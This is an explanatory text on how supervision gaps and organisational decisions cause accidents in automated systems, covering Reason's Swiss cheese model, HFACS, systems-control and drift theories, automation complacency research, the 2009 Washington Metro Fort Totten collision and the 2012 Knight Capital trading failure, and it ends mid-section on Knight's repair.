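# How supervision gaps and organisational decisions cause accidents in automated and AI-assisted systems

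## How investigators trace an accident beyond the operator

Accident investigators try to find out why a system caused harm and how to prevent it from happening again. An inquiry into an automated system usually begins with the person or program most directly involved, such as a driver who looked away or a program that sent the wrong command. Since the 1980s, safety researchers have argued that inquiries should also examine supervisors, managers and regulators, who have often made the mistake more likely, or its consequences worse, long before it happened. These researchers developed their methods for nuclear plants and aircraft, but the methods also apply to railways, trading software and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

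An *active failure* is the error or malfunction immediately before the harm. An *upstream cause* is an earlier decision or omission by a supervisor, manager or regulator that made the active failure more likely or its harm worse. The two can be far apart, as an invented accident shows.

### A forklift at 3:20 in the morning

A warehouse runs six driverless forklifts at night while one operator watches them from a control room. At 3:20 one morning, a forklift hits a cleaner who has knelt in an aisle to free a jammed floor polisher, and breaks his leg. Eleven seconds earlier, the forklift's laser scanner had triggered an amber "object uncertain" message on the operator's screen. A forklift waits after an amber message until the operator clears it. Site rules require her to check the camera picture first, but she cleared the message without looking.

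That is the active failure, and the scanner contributed to it because it could not distinguish a man from a piece of plastic. An investigator who stopped here would recommend retraining or dismissing the operator.

The operator had cleared about forty amber messages that night, nearly all of them set off by loose plastic wrap. A technician had reported the false alarms seven weeks before, but the floor manager postponed the repair because it would have taken the forklifts out of service for two days. He also knew that the whole night shift cleared messages without looking. The software logged every cleared message, but nobody read the log. The manager had sent the cleaners, who carried no radios, into the same aisles as the forklifts at the same hour. He had also broken company rules by rostering the operator after her yearly refresher course had lapsed. Two operators had shared the night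 shift until January, when the site director cut one post after eighteen months without an injury. The director also paid the floor manager a bonus based on pallets moved. The operator could halt one forklift from her desk, but she had to telephone the manager at home to halt all six.

Neither the manager nor the director touched the forklift, but if the company sacks the operator, her replacement will still be working alone the next night with the same amber messages on the screen.

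### Reason's layers of defence

The best-known account of such accidents comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of thinking about mistakes. Followers of the "person approach" look for inattention or carelessness in an individual and respond with warning posters, extra procedures, discipline and retraining. Followers of the "system approach" assume that people will err and ask why the defences failed. Reason grants that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally convenient. But he objects that mishaps fall into patterns, with the same circumstances leading different people, often the best ones, to make similar errors. An organisation that deals only with the culprit leaves those circumstances in place for the next person.

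In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, hazardous technologies have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer seldom does any harm. An accident happens when the holes in many layers line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

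Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. *Latent conditions* come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. They can provoke errors in the workplace, for example through understaffing or fatigue, and they can leave a lasting weakness in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Both happened in the warehouse, where the director's cut left a tired person alone with six machines and the unrepaired scanner made her warning signal unreliable.

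Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. The director may have had sound reasons for cutting a post after eighteen quiet months, but the cut still opened a hole in the defences. Calling a decision an upstream cause is a claim about its effects, and whether anyone is to blame is a separate question. Looking upstream is useful because people can find latent conditions before anyone gets hurt, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Nobody could have predicted that a polisher would jam at 3:20, but the technician had described the scanner seven weeks earlier.

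Counting layers can mislead, though. On paper, the warehouse had *safety redundancy*, meaning a second person or device able to prevent the harm when the first fails. The operator was meant to look when the scanner could not identify an object, but she had learned from the scanner's false alarms not to look, so one fault disabled both safeguards. This is called a *common-cause failure*. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on systems safety, accordingly ranks redundancy below eliminating the hazard, reducing needless complexity and fitting interlocks. Eliminating the hazard in the warehouse would mean parking the forklifts while the cleaners work.

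### HFACS, level by level

Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, discusses the Swiss cheese model's ten years of development and its critics. The immediate problem for investigators is that Reason never specified what the model's holes are in everyday operations. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) set out to name them in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. Scott Shappell, of the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical institute, and Douglas Wiegmann, of the University of Illinois, built their first set of categories from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. They refined it with data from the other US armed services and from civil aviation. By 2000 the system, known as HFACS, had been used to analyse about 1,000 military accidents. Estimates at the time attributed 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents to human error, but they thought that figure explained very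 little.

HFACS has four levels, and the investigator works through them backwards from the accident.

*Unsafe acts* are errors or violations. There are three types of error. Skill-based errors are slips of attention, memory or technique in well-practised work. Decision errors happen when someone carries out a plan as intended but the plan is wrong. Perceptual errors include misjudging altitude at night. Violations are wilful departures from the rules. An exceptional violation is an isolated act, out of character for the person and not condoned by management. A routine violation is a habit that people in authority tolerate, like driving slightly over the speed limit, so investigators can by definition trace it to somebody further up who did not enforce the rule.

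*Preconditions for unsafe acts* cover the operators' state (fatigue, distraction, complacency, illness, or a task beyond their capacities) and their practices, chiefly poor coordination and reporting unfit for duty. Shappell and Wiegmann describe a 1972 airliner crash in the Florida Everglades. The crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light, somebody had accidentally disconnected the automatic altitude hold, and nobody was watching the altitude.

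*Unsafe supervision* has four categories:

- Inadequate supervision: the supervisor does not provide the guidance, training or oversight that the job needs.
- Planned inappropriate operations: the schedule, the pace of work or the pairing of crew members puts people at unacceptable risk. Shappell and Wiegmann suspect this in the 1982 crash of an airliner into the Potomac River, where the captain repeatedly brushed aside a first officer who thought the engine readings looked wrong. They concede that the official report did not specifically address how the two came to fly together.
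- Failure to correct a known problem: the supervisor knows of a deficiency in a person, a machine or the training, and lets it continue. After a fatal crash, investigators often hear from a pilot's colleagues that they had seen it coming.
- Supervisory violations: the supervisor wilfully disregards a rule, for instance by letting someone fly without a current qualification.

These categories require different evidence. An investigator can establish inadequate supervision from what the supervisor did not do. For failure to correct a known problem, the investigator has to show that the supervisor knew about it, and for a supervisory violation, that the supervisor chose to break a rule. Any of these failures can produce a *supervision gap*, which is a task, system or person that someone was responsible for watching but nobody watched effectively.

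*Organisational influences* are the decisions of upper management. Resource management covers staff, money and equipment, and Shappell and Wiegmann observe that organisations often cut safety and training first when money is short. Organisational climate covers the chain of command, official policies, and the unofficial culture that may override them. Operational process covers the pace of work, incentives, procedures, and the checks managers use to learn about risks.

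Here is how the warehouse accident sorts.

| Level | Category | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Routine violation | The operator clears the message without looking, as the whole shift does |
| Preconditions | Adverse mental state | She is tired, and expects another piece of plastic |
| Preconditions | Poor coordination | The cleaner has no radio and cannot tell her where he is |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Nobody reviews how operators handle messages |
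| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | The manager puts cleaners and forklifts in the same aisles |
| Unsafe supervision | Failure to correct a known problem | He postpones the scanner repair and tolerates the shift's habit |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisory violation | He rosters the operator after her course has lapsed |
| Organisational influences | Resources | The director cuts the second operator |
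| Organisational influences | Climate | Only the manager, asleep at home, may halt the whole fleet |
| Organisational influences | Process | The bonus rewards pallets moved, and reading the log is nobody's job |

Investigators could dispute some of these entries. One might classify the operator's click as a skill-based error, a lapse of attention by someone who had made the same movement forty times. The scanner's defect has no row because HFACS classifies human causes. The analysis can include a faulty machine only through the people who designed it, bought it or left it running. This limit matters when a program carries out the last step before the harm.

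### Accidents as failures of control

A table that lists what each person did wrong leaves out how those errors combined. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that new technology is changing how accidents happen, and that the most useful models look beyond blame to social and organisational structures. Her own model, drawn from systems theory, treats safety as something an organisation has to keep under control, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and an accident as a failure of that control.

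A controller may be a person, a program, a department or a regulator. It needs a goal, a way to act, feedback on the results, and a correct model of the thing it controls. A thermostat, for example, has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a built-in assumption that the thermometer shows the temperature of the room. If the thermostat is mounted directly above a radiator, that assumption is wrong and the room stays cold, even though every component works. This approach differs from a search for a broken part or a careless person because it recognises that an accident can happen even when each component does what its designer intended.

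In the warehouse, the operator's goal of protecting people conflicted with her goal of keeping pallets moving. She could act on one forklift at a time. Her feedback was mostly false alarms, and after enough of them her model of the situation had become "amber means plastic". The director saw two figures, pallets moved and injuries, and neither changes on the day an operator stops looking at the camera. He therefore saw no evidence against his belief that one operator was enough. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, names several faults of this sort, including poorly assigned roles, missing or late feedback, and wrongly prioritised goals.

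Stringfellow considers the existing methods for analysing human and organisational hazards to be, at best, elaborate schemes for classifying errors. In her view, designers have to prevent errors, and a label does not tell them how. In the warehouse case, an investigator using HFACS would record "failure to correct a known problem". Analysing control would instead lead the investigator to ask why the technician's report ended up with a manager whose bonus depended on ignoring it, which suggests sending such reports to someone else. However, the standard categories in HFACS let an investigator count the same failing across a thousand accidents, which is hard to do with a thousand separate diagrams of who controlled whom.

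### How an organisation drifts

Neither approach explains very well why sensible people let things get so bad, so investigators often turn to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes an organisation as moving within three limits: financial failure, unbearable workload for staff, and safety. Beyond the safety limit, an accident can happen at any time. Managers steer away from financial failure by cutting costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both push the organisation towards the safety limit, and it will eventually cross that limit unless something pushes back.

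This can happen without anyone choosing danger. The warehouse director saved a salary, the operators saved a few seconds on each message, and nothing went wrong in either case. Each success looked like evidence that they could safely cut a little more. The director used the eighteen quiet months before the cut to justify running the warehouse with one operator, although those months were only evidence about running it with two.

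Competitive businesses are under constant pressure to adapt, so Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, calls for visible indicators of where safe conditions end. The share of messages that operators cleared without opening the camera picture would have been a good indicator. Drift from safe to unsafe conditions is also hard to capture after an accident. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight methods of accident analysis against seven principles drawn from Rasmussen's work, and no method covered all seven. The best was AcciMap, a charting method that Rasmussen created. It missed only drift, because a static chart cannot show change over time. An investigator who wants to see drift therefore has to arrange the decisions by date.

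### Why people watch automation badly

The director's cut also rested on the assumption, which most people share, that watching a machine is easy. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge disputed this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. She describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate. These are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly.

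Taking over is hard because skills decay without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner, just when the process is going wrong and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a picture of what the process is doing. The warehouse operator had eleven seconds to form one, whereas Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

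Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks down. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

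Her paper argued from existing studies. A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) directly tested one part of the argument in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments, with 40 people on a computer flight simulation, to study *automation complacency*, the decline in a person's watchfulness over an automated system that seldom fails. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is the source for the details. It describes an experiment of matching design with 24 adults, very probably the first of the two.

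Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and each fault was a shift in the pointer of one of four gauges. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key. For half the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told all the participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching the faults it missed.

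In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. In each of the eleven blocks after that, the people with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults the routine missed. Detection in the variable group rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while in the constant group it stayed low. For the last twenty minutes the researchers switched the routine off, and the constant group improved but never caught up. To the researchers' surprise, people stopped checking the constant routine as readily when it caught 9 faults as when it caught 14.

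In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people given only the monitoring task detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. This may not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour rule, because she was writing about displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a fault appeared about every forty seconds in this task if the rate was the same as in the 1992 report. The laboratory automation was also far less reliable than anything a company would have one person monitor, since even the better version missed one fault in eight. The researchers expected complacency to persist at reliabilities of 99 per cent and above, but they did not test this.

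HFACS classifies complacency as part of the operator's state of mind, but in the experiment, the researchers produced or prevented it by changing the automation's schedule while giving everybody the same instructions. An investigator who records an operator's complacency has therefore described a symptom, and part of the cause may lie with whoever designed the job. Bainbridge had already ruled out making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

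### Five questions for any case

From these accounts, an investigator can draw five questions to ask about any accident, whether a train driver or an AI agent took the last step.

1. *What was decided?* The answer should be a dated decision about staffing, repairs, schedules or review, with the name of whoever made it and the reasons at the time. "Poor safety culture" is too vague to check.

2. *What warning existed?* In the warehouse there was the technician's report, and there was the log. The time between the first available warning and the organisation's recognition of what it meant is the *detection lag*, here at least seven weeks.

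3. *Who received it?* A warning can reach someone who lacks the power to act, or someone with a reason to set it aside. The technician's report reached a manager who would have lost two days of pallets.

4. *Who could stop the system?* *Stop authority* is the recognised right and the practical means to halt a system without first winning an argument. Reason points out that organisations with unusually good safety records, such as air traffic control centres, hand control to the experts on the spot when an emergency comes. The warehouse operator would have had to wake her manager.

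5. *Who checked the monitor?* A *monitor* is any person, team, program or outside body whose job is to notice when a system goes wrong. The scanner was one and the operator was another. Bainbridge's worry about the broken alarm applies to both of them, and in the warehouse nobody had the job of finding out whether either still worked. At forty a night, the log held about two thousand cleared messages from the seven weeks after the technician's report.

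## The Washington Metro collision of 2009: a known fault and an overseer without power

At about 4:58 p.m. on Monday 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station at about 49 mph. The collision killed the driver of the moving train and eight passengers in its front car, and 52 people went to hospital. The trains belonged to the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), usually known as Metro.

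The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, spent thirteen months on the case. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), identifies the active failure as an electrical fault that hid the stopped train from the control system, and does not blame the driver. The same kind of fault had nearly caused two collisions in 2005, and Metro's engineers had responded with a test that would have revealed the 2009 fault.

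### How a stopped train disappeared

Metro's lines are divided into about 3,000 *track circuits*, sections of track that each detect whether a train is present. A transmitter at one end sends a signal along the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it holds up a relay (an electromagnetic switch), and the system treats the track as empty. When a train enters the circuit, its wheels and axles divert the signal from one rail to the other before it reaches the receiver, so the relay drops and the system treats the track as occupied. Engineers call this design *fail-safe* because a broken wire or dead transmitter also cuts off the signal, which makes the track register as occupied.

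The same equipment controls speed by sending each train a limit based on which circuits ahead are occupied. It sends the limit only through a circuit that detects the train. If none arrives, the train's limit defaults to zero and it slows to a stop.

Near Fort Totten, the transmitter electronics of a 738-foot circuit called B2-304 were producing stray pulses, known as parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal rack that held the equipment, without ever passing through the rails. They kept time with the real signal and were strong enough to hold up the relay, which therefore showed empty track even with a train standing there. The collision followed in four steps:

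1. At 4:56:41, train 112 lost its 55 mph speed command because the train in front, train 214, was still partly on a working circuit. Train 112 stopped about 20 seconds later, and its driver told the passengers that there was a train ahead.
2. Train 214 rolled fully into B2-304 at about 25 mph and vanished from the system. It lost its own speed command and stopped inside the circuit. Its driver assumed that he was too close to the next train, which was standing at Fort Totten.
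3. At 4:57:20, with B2-304 showing empty track, the system sent train 112 a command of 55 mph again. The train accelerated automatically.
4. The track curved, and the driver of train 112 had a full view of the stopped train only from 470 feet away. She pressed the emergency brake. The NTSB calculated that even if she had braked the instant the train came into full view, she would have hit it at about 24 mph. A delay of three seconds raised that to 44 mph.

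The NTSB cites the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to explain why the operator would have trusted the automatic system. But the finding in her favour is based on the distances. However alert she was, she first had to recognise that the other train was standing still and that her own was not braking.

The driver of train 214 was breaking a rule by driving manually in the rush hour, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop his train at the right place on the platform. He had also been slowing down behind the train in front, so he came to rest inside the faulty circuit, B2-304. The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days, more than a thousand going by the normal timetable, but the others had been moving fast enough to coast on to the next circuit. The NTSB recorded the driver's violation, but pointed out that the circuit was failing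 to detect trains in both manual and automatic mode, and that congestion could have slowed an automatic train there too.

### The near-collisions at Rosslyn

On 7 June 2005, a circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a stopped train. The train behind was running automatically, but its driver saw the danger and stopped about 50 feet short. When the first train left, his own train moved into the same circuit and also went undetected. The next driver used his emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short. A Metro engineer learned of the incidents an hour and a half later, when he happened to overhear somebody mention emergency braking in the tunnel.

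He and two colleagues saw from the recorded data that the circuit was failing to detect trains in its middle, and immediately restricted that section to one train at a time. They never established the cause. They suspected a short between two cables, but the circuit began working when they cut the tie that held the cables together, so they could not test the idea. Metro replaced every component. One engineer kept the old electronics in his office and examined them, but his spectrum analyser could not measure the frequencies at which the stray pulses would have appeared.

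Investigators tested those same parts in August 2009 and found parasitic oscillation like that at Fort Totten. Old records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988. Metro took more than sixteen years to recognise the problem, and another four passed before anyone knew the cause.

The engineers did not know the cause, but they created two useful safeguards. The first was a better test. Technicians check a circuit by laying a *shunt*, a conductor that imitates a train's axle, across the rails and seeing whether the relay drops. Metro's 1982 written instruction required one shunt near the transmitter. Rosslyn had shown that a circuit could pass there and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so on 19 June 2005 Metro issued a bulletin requiring a second shunt at the midpoint.

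The second safeguard was a program that searched the records for circuits that appeared to empty less than three seconds after the train reached the next one, too soon for even a four-car train to have left. Engineers ran it weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. After the Fort Totten collision, some managers said they had been running it monthly or weekly, but a superintendent could find no records of this.

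### Why technicians did not use the better test

Investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor who had all worked for Metro in 2005. None of them knew about the 2005 bulletin.

Metro had announced the new test without changing the 1982 instruction that technicians followed. The form in that document had boxes for a shunt at each end of the circuit but none for the middle. In October 2006 a second bulletin required three shunts whenever crews fitted a particular replacement part, but the supervisor thought it applied only to a high-current version. Metro was still drafting new procedures in 2008, and one of them took effect on 22 June 2009, the day of the collision.

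Employees were supposed to sign for each bulletin, but Metro kept the signature sheets for only two years, so nobody could establish after the 2009 collision who had received the 2005 bulletin. After an earlier fatal collision, at Shady Grove station in 1996, the NTSB had recommended that staff sign to confirm that they had read and understood safety notices. Metro adopted the signing rule in response, and in 1997 the NTSB judged this acceptable and closed the recommendation, although neither organisation had established that signing would change how technicians tested circuits.

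This resembles HFACS's "failure to correct a known problem", although the engineers who knew about the problem did not supervise the technicians. Metro had a supervision gap because nobody checked whether crews used the new test.

On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced the part that fed circuit B2-304's signal into the rails. To make the relay rise, they had to increase the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. The new setting was within the equipment's limits, but it made the stray pulses strong enough to hold up the relay by themselves. The circuit was also *bobbing*, or switching between "occupied" and "empty" with no train nearby, as it had done on and off since December 2007.

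The crew leader telephoned her supervisor, who told the crew to stay and watch two trains go through. They noticed no problem, although recorded data show the circuit failed to detect the first train. The crew leader reported the bobbing to the maintenance centre and went off duty. She later said she had tested the circuit with three shunts. The NTSB doubted that any of them had been in the middle of the circuit, because it consistently failed there when NTSB investigators tested it.

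A second crew arrived the next day for a routine inspection and tested the circuit with the single shunt from the 1982 instruction. The circuit passed. The crew saw it bobbing, but the problem cleared while they investigated, so they did not report it. They also did not know that the maintenance centre had already opened a work order. Nobody acted on that order before the collision, and because it had no incident ticket, it never appeared on the lists that managers reviewed.

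Metro gave priority to repairs that affected train movements. The first crew's supervisor told investigators that technicians should shut down a doubtful circuit and deal with the consequences later, but he did not know whether they were all taught this. "The mentality now is move trains," he said. He did not know of any case where technicians had taken out of service a circuit that was bobbing or had failed its test.

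In a similar case at Fort Totten in January 2008, technicians shut down a circuit on the opposite track because it was not detecting trains consistently. They put the old part back, adjusted the circuit and recorded that it had passed. The data show that it continued to detect trains inconsistently until Metro replaced its electronics in August 2009. These technicians had used their authority to shut the circuit down, but they restarted it without a reliable way of knowing that it was safe.

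### Eight thousand alarms a week

Metro's control centre received about 5,000 alarms a week for track circuits that showed a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that showed empty track where the computer expected a train. That averages about one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of Metro's 3,000 track circuits caused most of the alarms.

Metro classed these alarms as minor because they were so common. If a controller did not acknowledge a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The warning symbol on the track diagram also disappeared whenever the circuit seemed to recover. The software deleted any train from the display, without an alarm, if its circuits had all shown empty for 30 seconds. This rule removed more than 1,000 "ghost trains" each week, which were false images created by faulty circuits, but it could also remove a real train.

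The failures at B2-304 would have produced alarms throughout the five days before the collision. The NTSB concluded that the number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and found that Metro had not made clear how they should respond to one. Metro's computer cleared the message and the trains kept running, whereas in the warehouse the operator had to click before a forklift could move. Repairing the hundred worst circuits would have removed most of the alarms and given controllers a reason to read the rest.

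More attentive controllers would probably not have saved train 112 in its last minute, because their screens took train positions from the same track circuits that governed the speed commands. The fault in B2-304 therefore affected both, a common-cause failure. The alarms could have been useful earlier, as a reason to restrict traffic and send someone to test the circuit.

### What the overseers could require

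Metro's board of six directors had authority over the general manager. Its chairman testified that the board did not routinely ask about unfinished safety work and relied on managers to raise problems, saying "we don't second guess them on that." Metro's safety plan required the general manager to report such work to the board regularly. Three days after the collision, the directors received a safety presentation that covered escalator injuries, derailments and train doors, but left out the unfinished work and the findings of outside audits.

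Metro's outside monitor was the Tri-State Oversight Committee, which Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia had set up in 1997. It had six members, only one of them full-time, and before the collision it met four times a year. It could review and approve Metro's safety plan, require internal safety reviews, and send a contractor to audit Metro every three years. But it could not set safety standards or make Metro obey its own rules, and its members needed Metro's permission to enter the property for inspections. It also could not compel Metro to carry out the corrective plans that resulted from audits and accidents. In February 2010, 48 of these plans were still open, including two from Rosslyn.

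The Federal Transit Administration gave grants to transit systems and required states to appoint overseers. It had no legal power to write or enforce general safety rules for those systems, and it could not reject a state's choice of overseer. It could audit the committee, and its 2005 audit found nine deficiencies. Federal law allowed states to create stronger overseers, as California and Massachusetts had done by giving theirs the power to make and enforce safety rules.

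The NTSB could not give Metro orders either. In 2006 it recommended that Metro retire its oldest cars early or strengthen them against collisions. Metro replied that strengthening them was not feasible and that the cars would stay in service until new ones arrived. All six cars of train 112 were of this type. The collision left no survivable space in about 63 feet of the front car, or 84 per cent of its length.

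### The official cause

The NTSB named two things as the probable cause. One was the failure of the track-circuit electronics. The other was Metro's failure to ensure that the test developed after Rosslyn was "institutionalized and used systemwide". It listed six contributing factors separately:

- Metro's lack of a safety culture
- Metro's failure to maintain and monitor the train control system effectively
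- the manufacturer's failure to provide a maintenance plan that would detect stray signals
- ineffective safety oversight by Metro's board
- the Tri-State committee's ineffective oversight and lack of authority
- the Federal Transit Administration's lack of legal power to oversee safety

It treated the old cars as a reason for how many people died and how severe the injuries were, not as a cause of the collision.

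After clearing the wreckage, investigators laid a shunt in the middle of B2-304 and the relay stayed up, indicating an empty track. A technician who had done the same on 17 or 18 June would have seen that the circuit was unsafe. The overseers' part in the accident is less certain, because a stronger committee might have spent its effort on other problems. Still, the existing committee had two unfinished plans from Rosslyn before it and could not force Metro to complete them.

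### Repairs to the railway and its oversight

After the collision, Metro ordered drivers to run all trains by hand until it could be sure of the automatic system. This did not remove the danger, because the track circuits still set the speed limits for trains in manual mode. Between late October and the end of December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits. They found stray pulses reaching the receiver in 82 of them, and Metro judged the pulses in eight of those strong enough to need correction. The NTSB wanted Metro to permanently remove that generation of electronics. It also asked Metro to regularly schedule the new oscillation test, since Metro's procedure required it only when a circuit had been altered or somebody ordered a check.

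Engineers began reviewing the results of the post-Rosslyn program twice a day, and Metro started work on a version that would raise alerts in real time with fewer false alarms. Metro also had the chief safety officer report directly to the general manager, as the Tri-State committee had requested in October 2008, and gave the committee access to Metro property.

In December 2009, the US transportation secretary sent Congress a draft law that would let the federal government set and enforce transit safety standards and would require state overseers to be financially independent of the systems they oversaw. Metro now notifies an outside body, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, about accidents. WMATA's *Final Report of Investigation A&I* (2026) describes a collision involving a maintenance vehicle and a flatcar at Columbia Heights station at 2:24 a.m. on 10 August 2025. Nobody was hurt.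 Metro's safety staff heard about it at 2:29, and the commission at 3:43.

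## Knight Capital, 2012: automated trading with no working stop procedure

At 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012, as the New York Stock Exchange opened, a program at the broker Knight Capital began sending orders that no customer had placed. Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Over the next 45 minutes, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it was left with.

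The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, published its findings fourteen months later in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Unlike the NTSB's report on the Metro collision, the order is a legal settlement, written to establish which rules the firm had broken. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings. The active failure was an incomplete software release, but the upstream causes went back to 2003.

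### How 212 orders produced four million trades

The program was a router called SMARS. It split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. The failure took nine years to assemble:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers in working reach of incoming orders.
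2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up completed trades and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This disabled it for Power Peg, which nobody retested.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.
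4. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working count of completed trades.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but Knight had not connected that record to SMARS, its order router. The router could therefore send orders without what Leveson calls feedback.

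Engineers install software in stages so that a fault shows up while it affects only a few machines. Knight's staged installation probably tested very little, because the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August. Time was also short. The SEC had approved the programme only on 3 July, and Gandel's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) reports three other trading-rule changes that the exchange issued on the day the programme started. But nobody has shown that haste caused the technician's omission.

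Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The final figure also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed its unwanted positions, which consisted of about $3.5 billion of stock it had bought and about $3.15 billion it had sold short. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, report that volume on the exchange was 12 per cent above the recent average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. At 9:58 it peaked at about six times the average. Because trading accelerated, stopping the router in the first five minutes would probably have avoided more of the loss than the average per minute suggests.

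### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for early trading under the new programme, and as SMARS processed them, an internal system began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened.

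Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the accident.

Metro's controllers had been receiving 8,000 alarms a week, whereas these emails were few and named the faulty part of the system. Even so, the wording might have misled a careful reader, because Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years before and "disabled" could have looked like the correct state. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap, the web operations engineer John Allspaw asks whether the recipients had seen such emails before and whether they trusted them. The SEC's order does not settle this. If harmless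 versions arrived every week, staff had learned to ignore them, as the warehouse operator learned to ignore amber messages.

### Risk limits that could not block an order

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled orders internally. All these checks came before SMARS, so they passed the 212 orders, which were valid at that point. Knight had no adequate check on what came out of SMARS, such as comparing the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. It capped the price of some orders, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, as these 212 were.

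The unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, which Knight used to hold trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. That morning's trades left positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and it had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

Knight relied on people watching a monitoring tool, PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but because the account held shares from several sources, they could not quickly work out where the new positions had come from.

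One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Other groups had written procedures for releasing software, but Knight had none for SMARS, one of the main programs it used to send orders to the market. Knight also did not require a second technician to check a release.

### A repair that spread the fault

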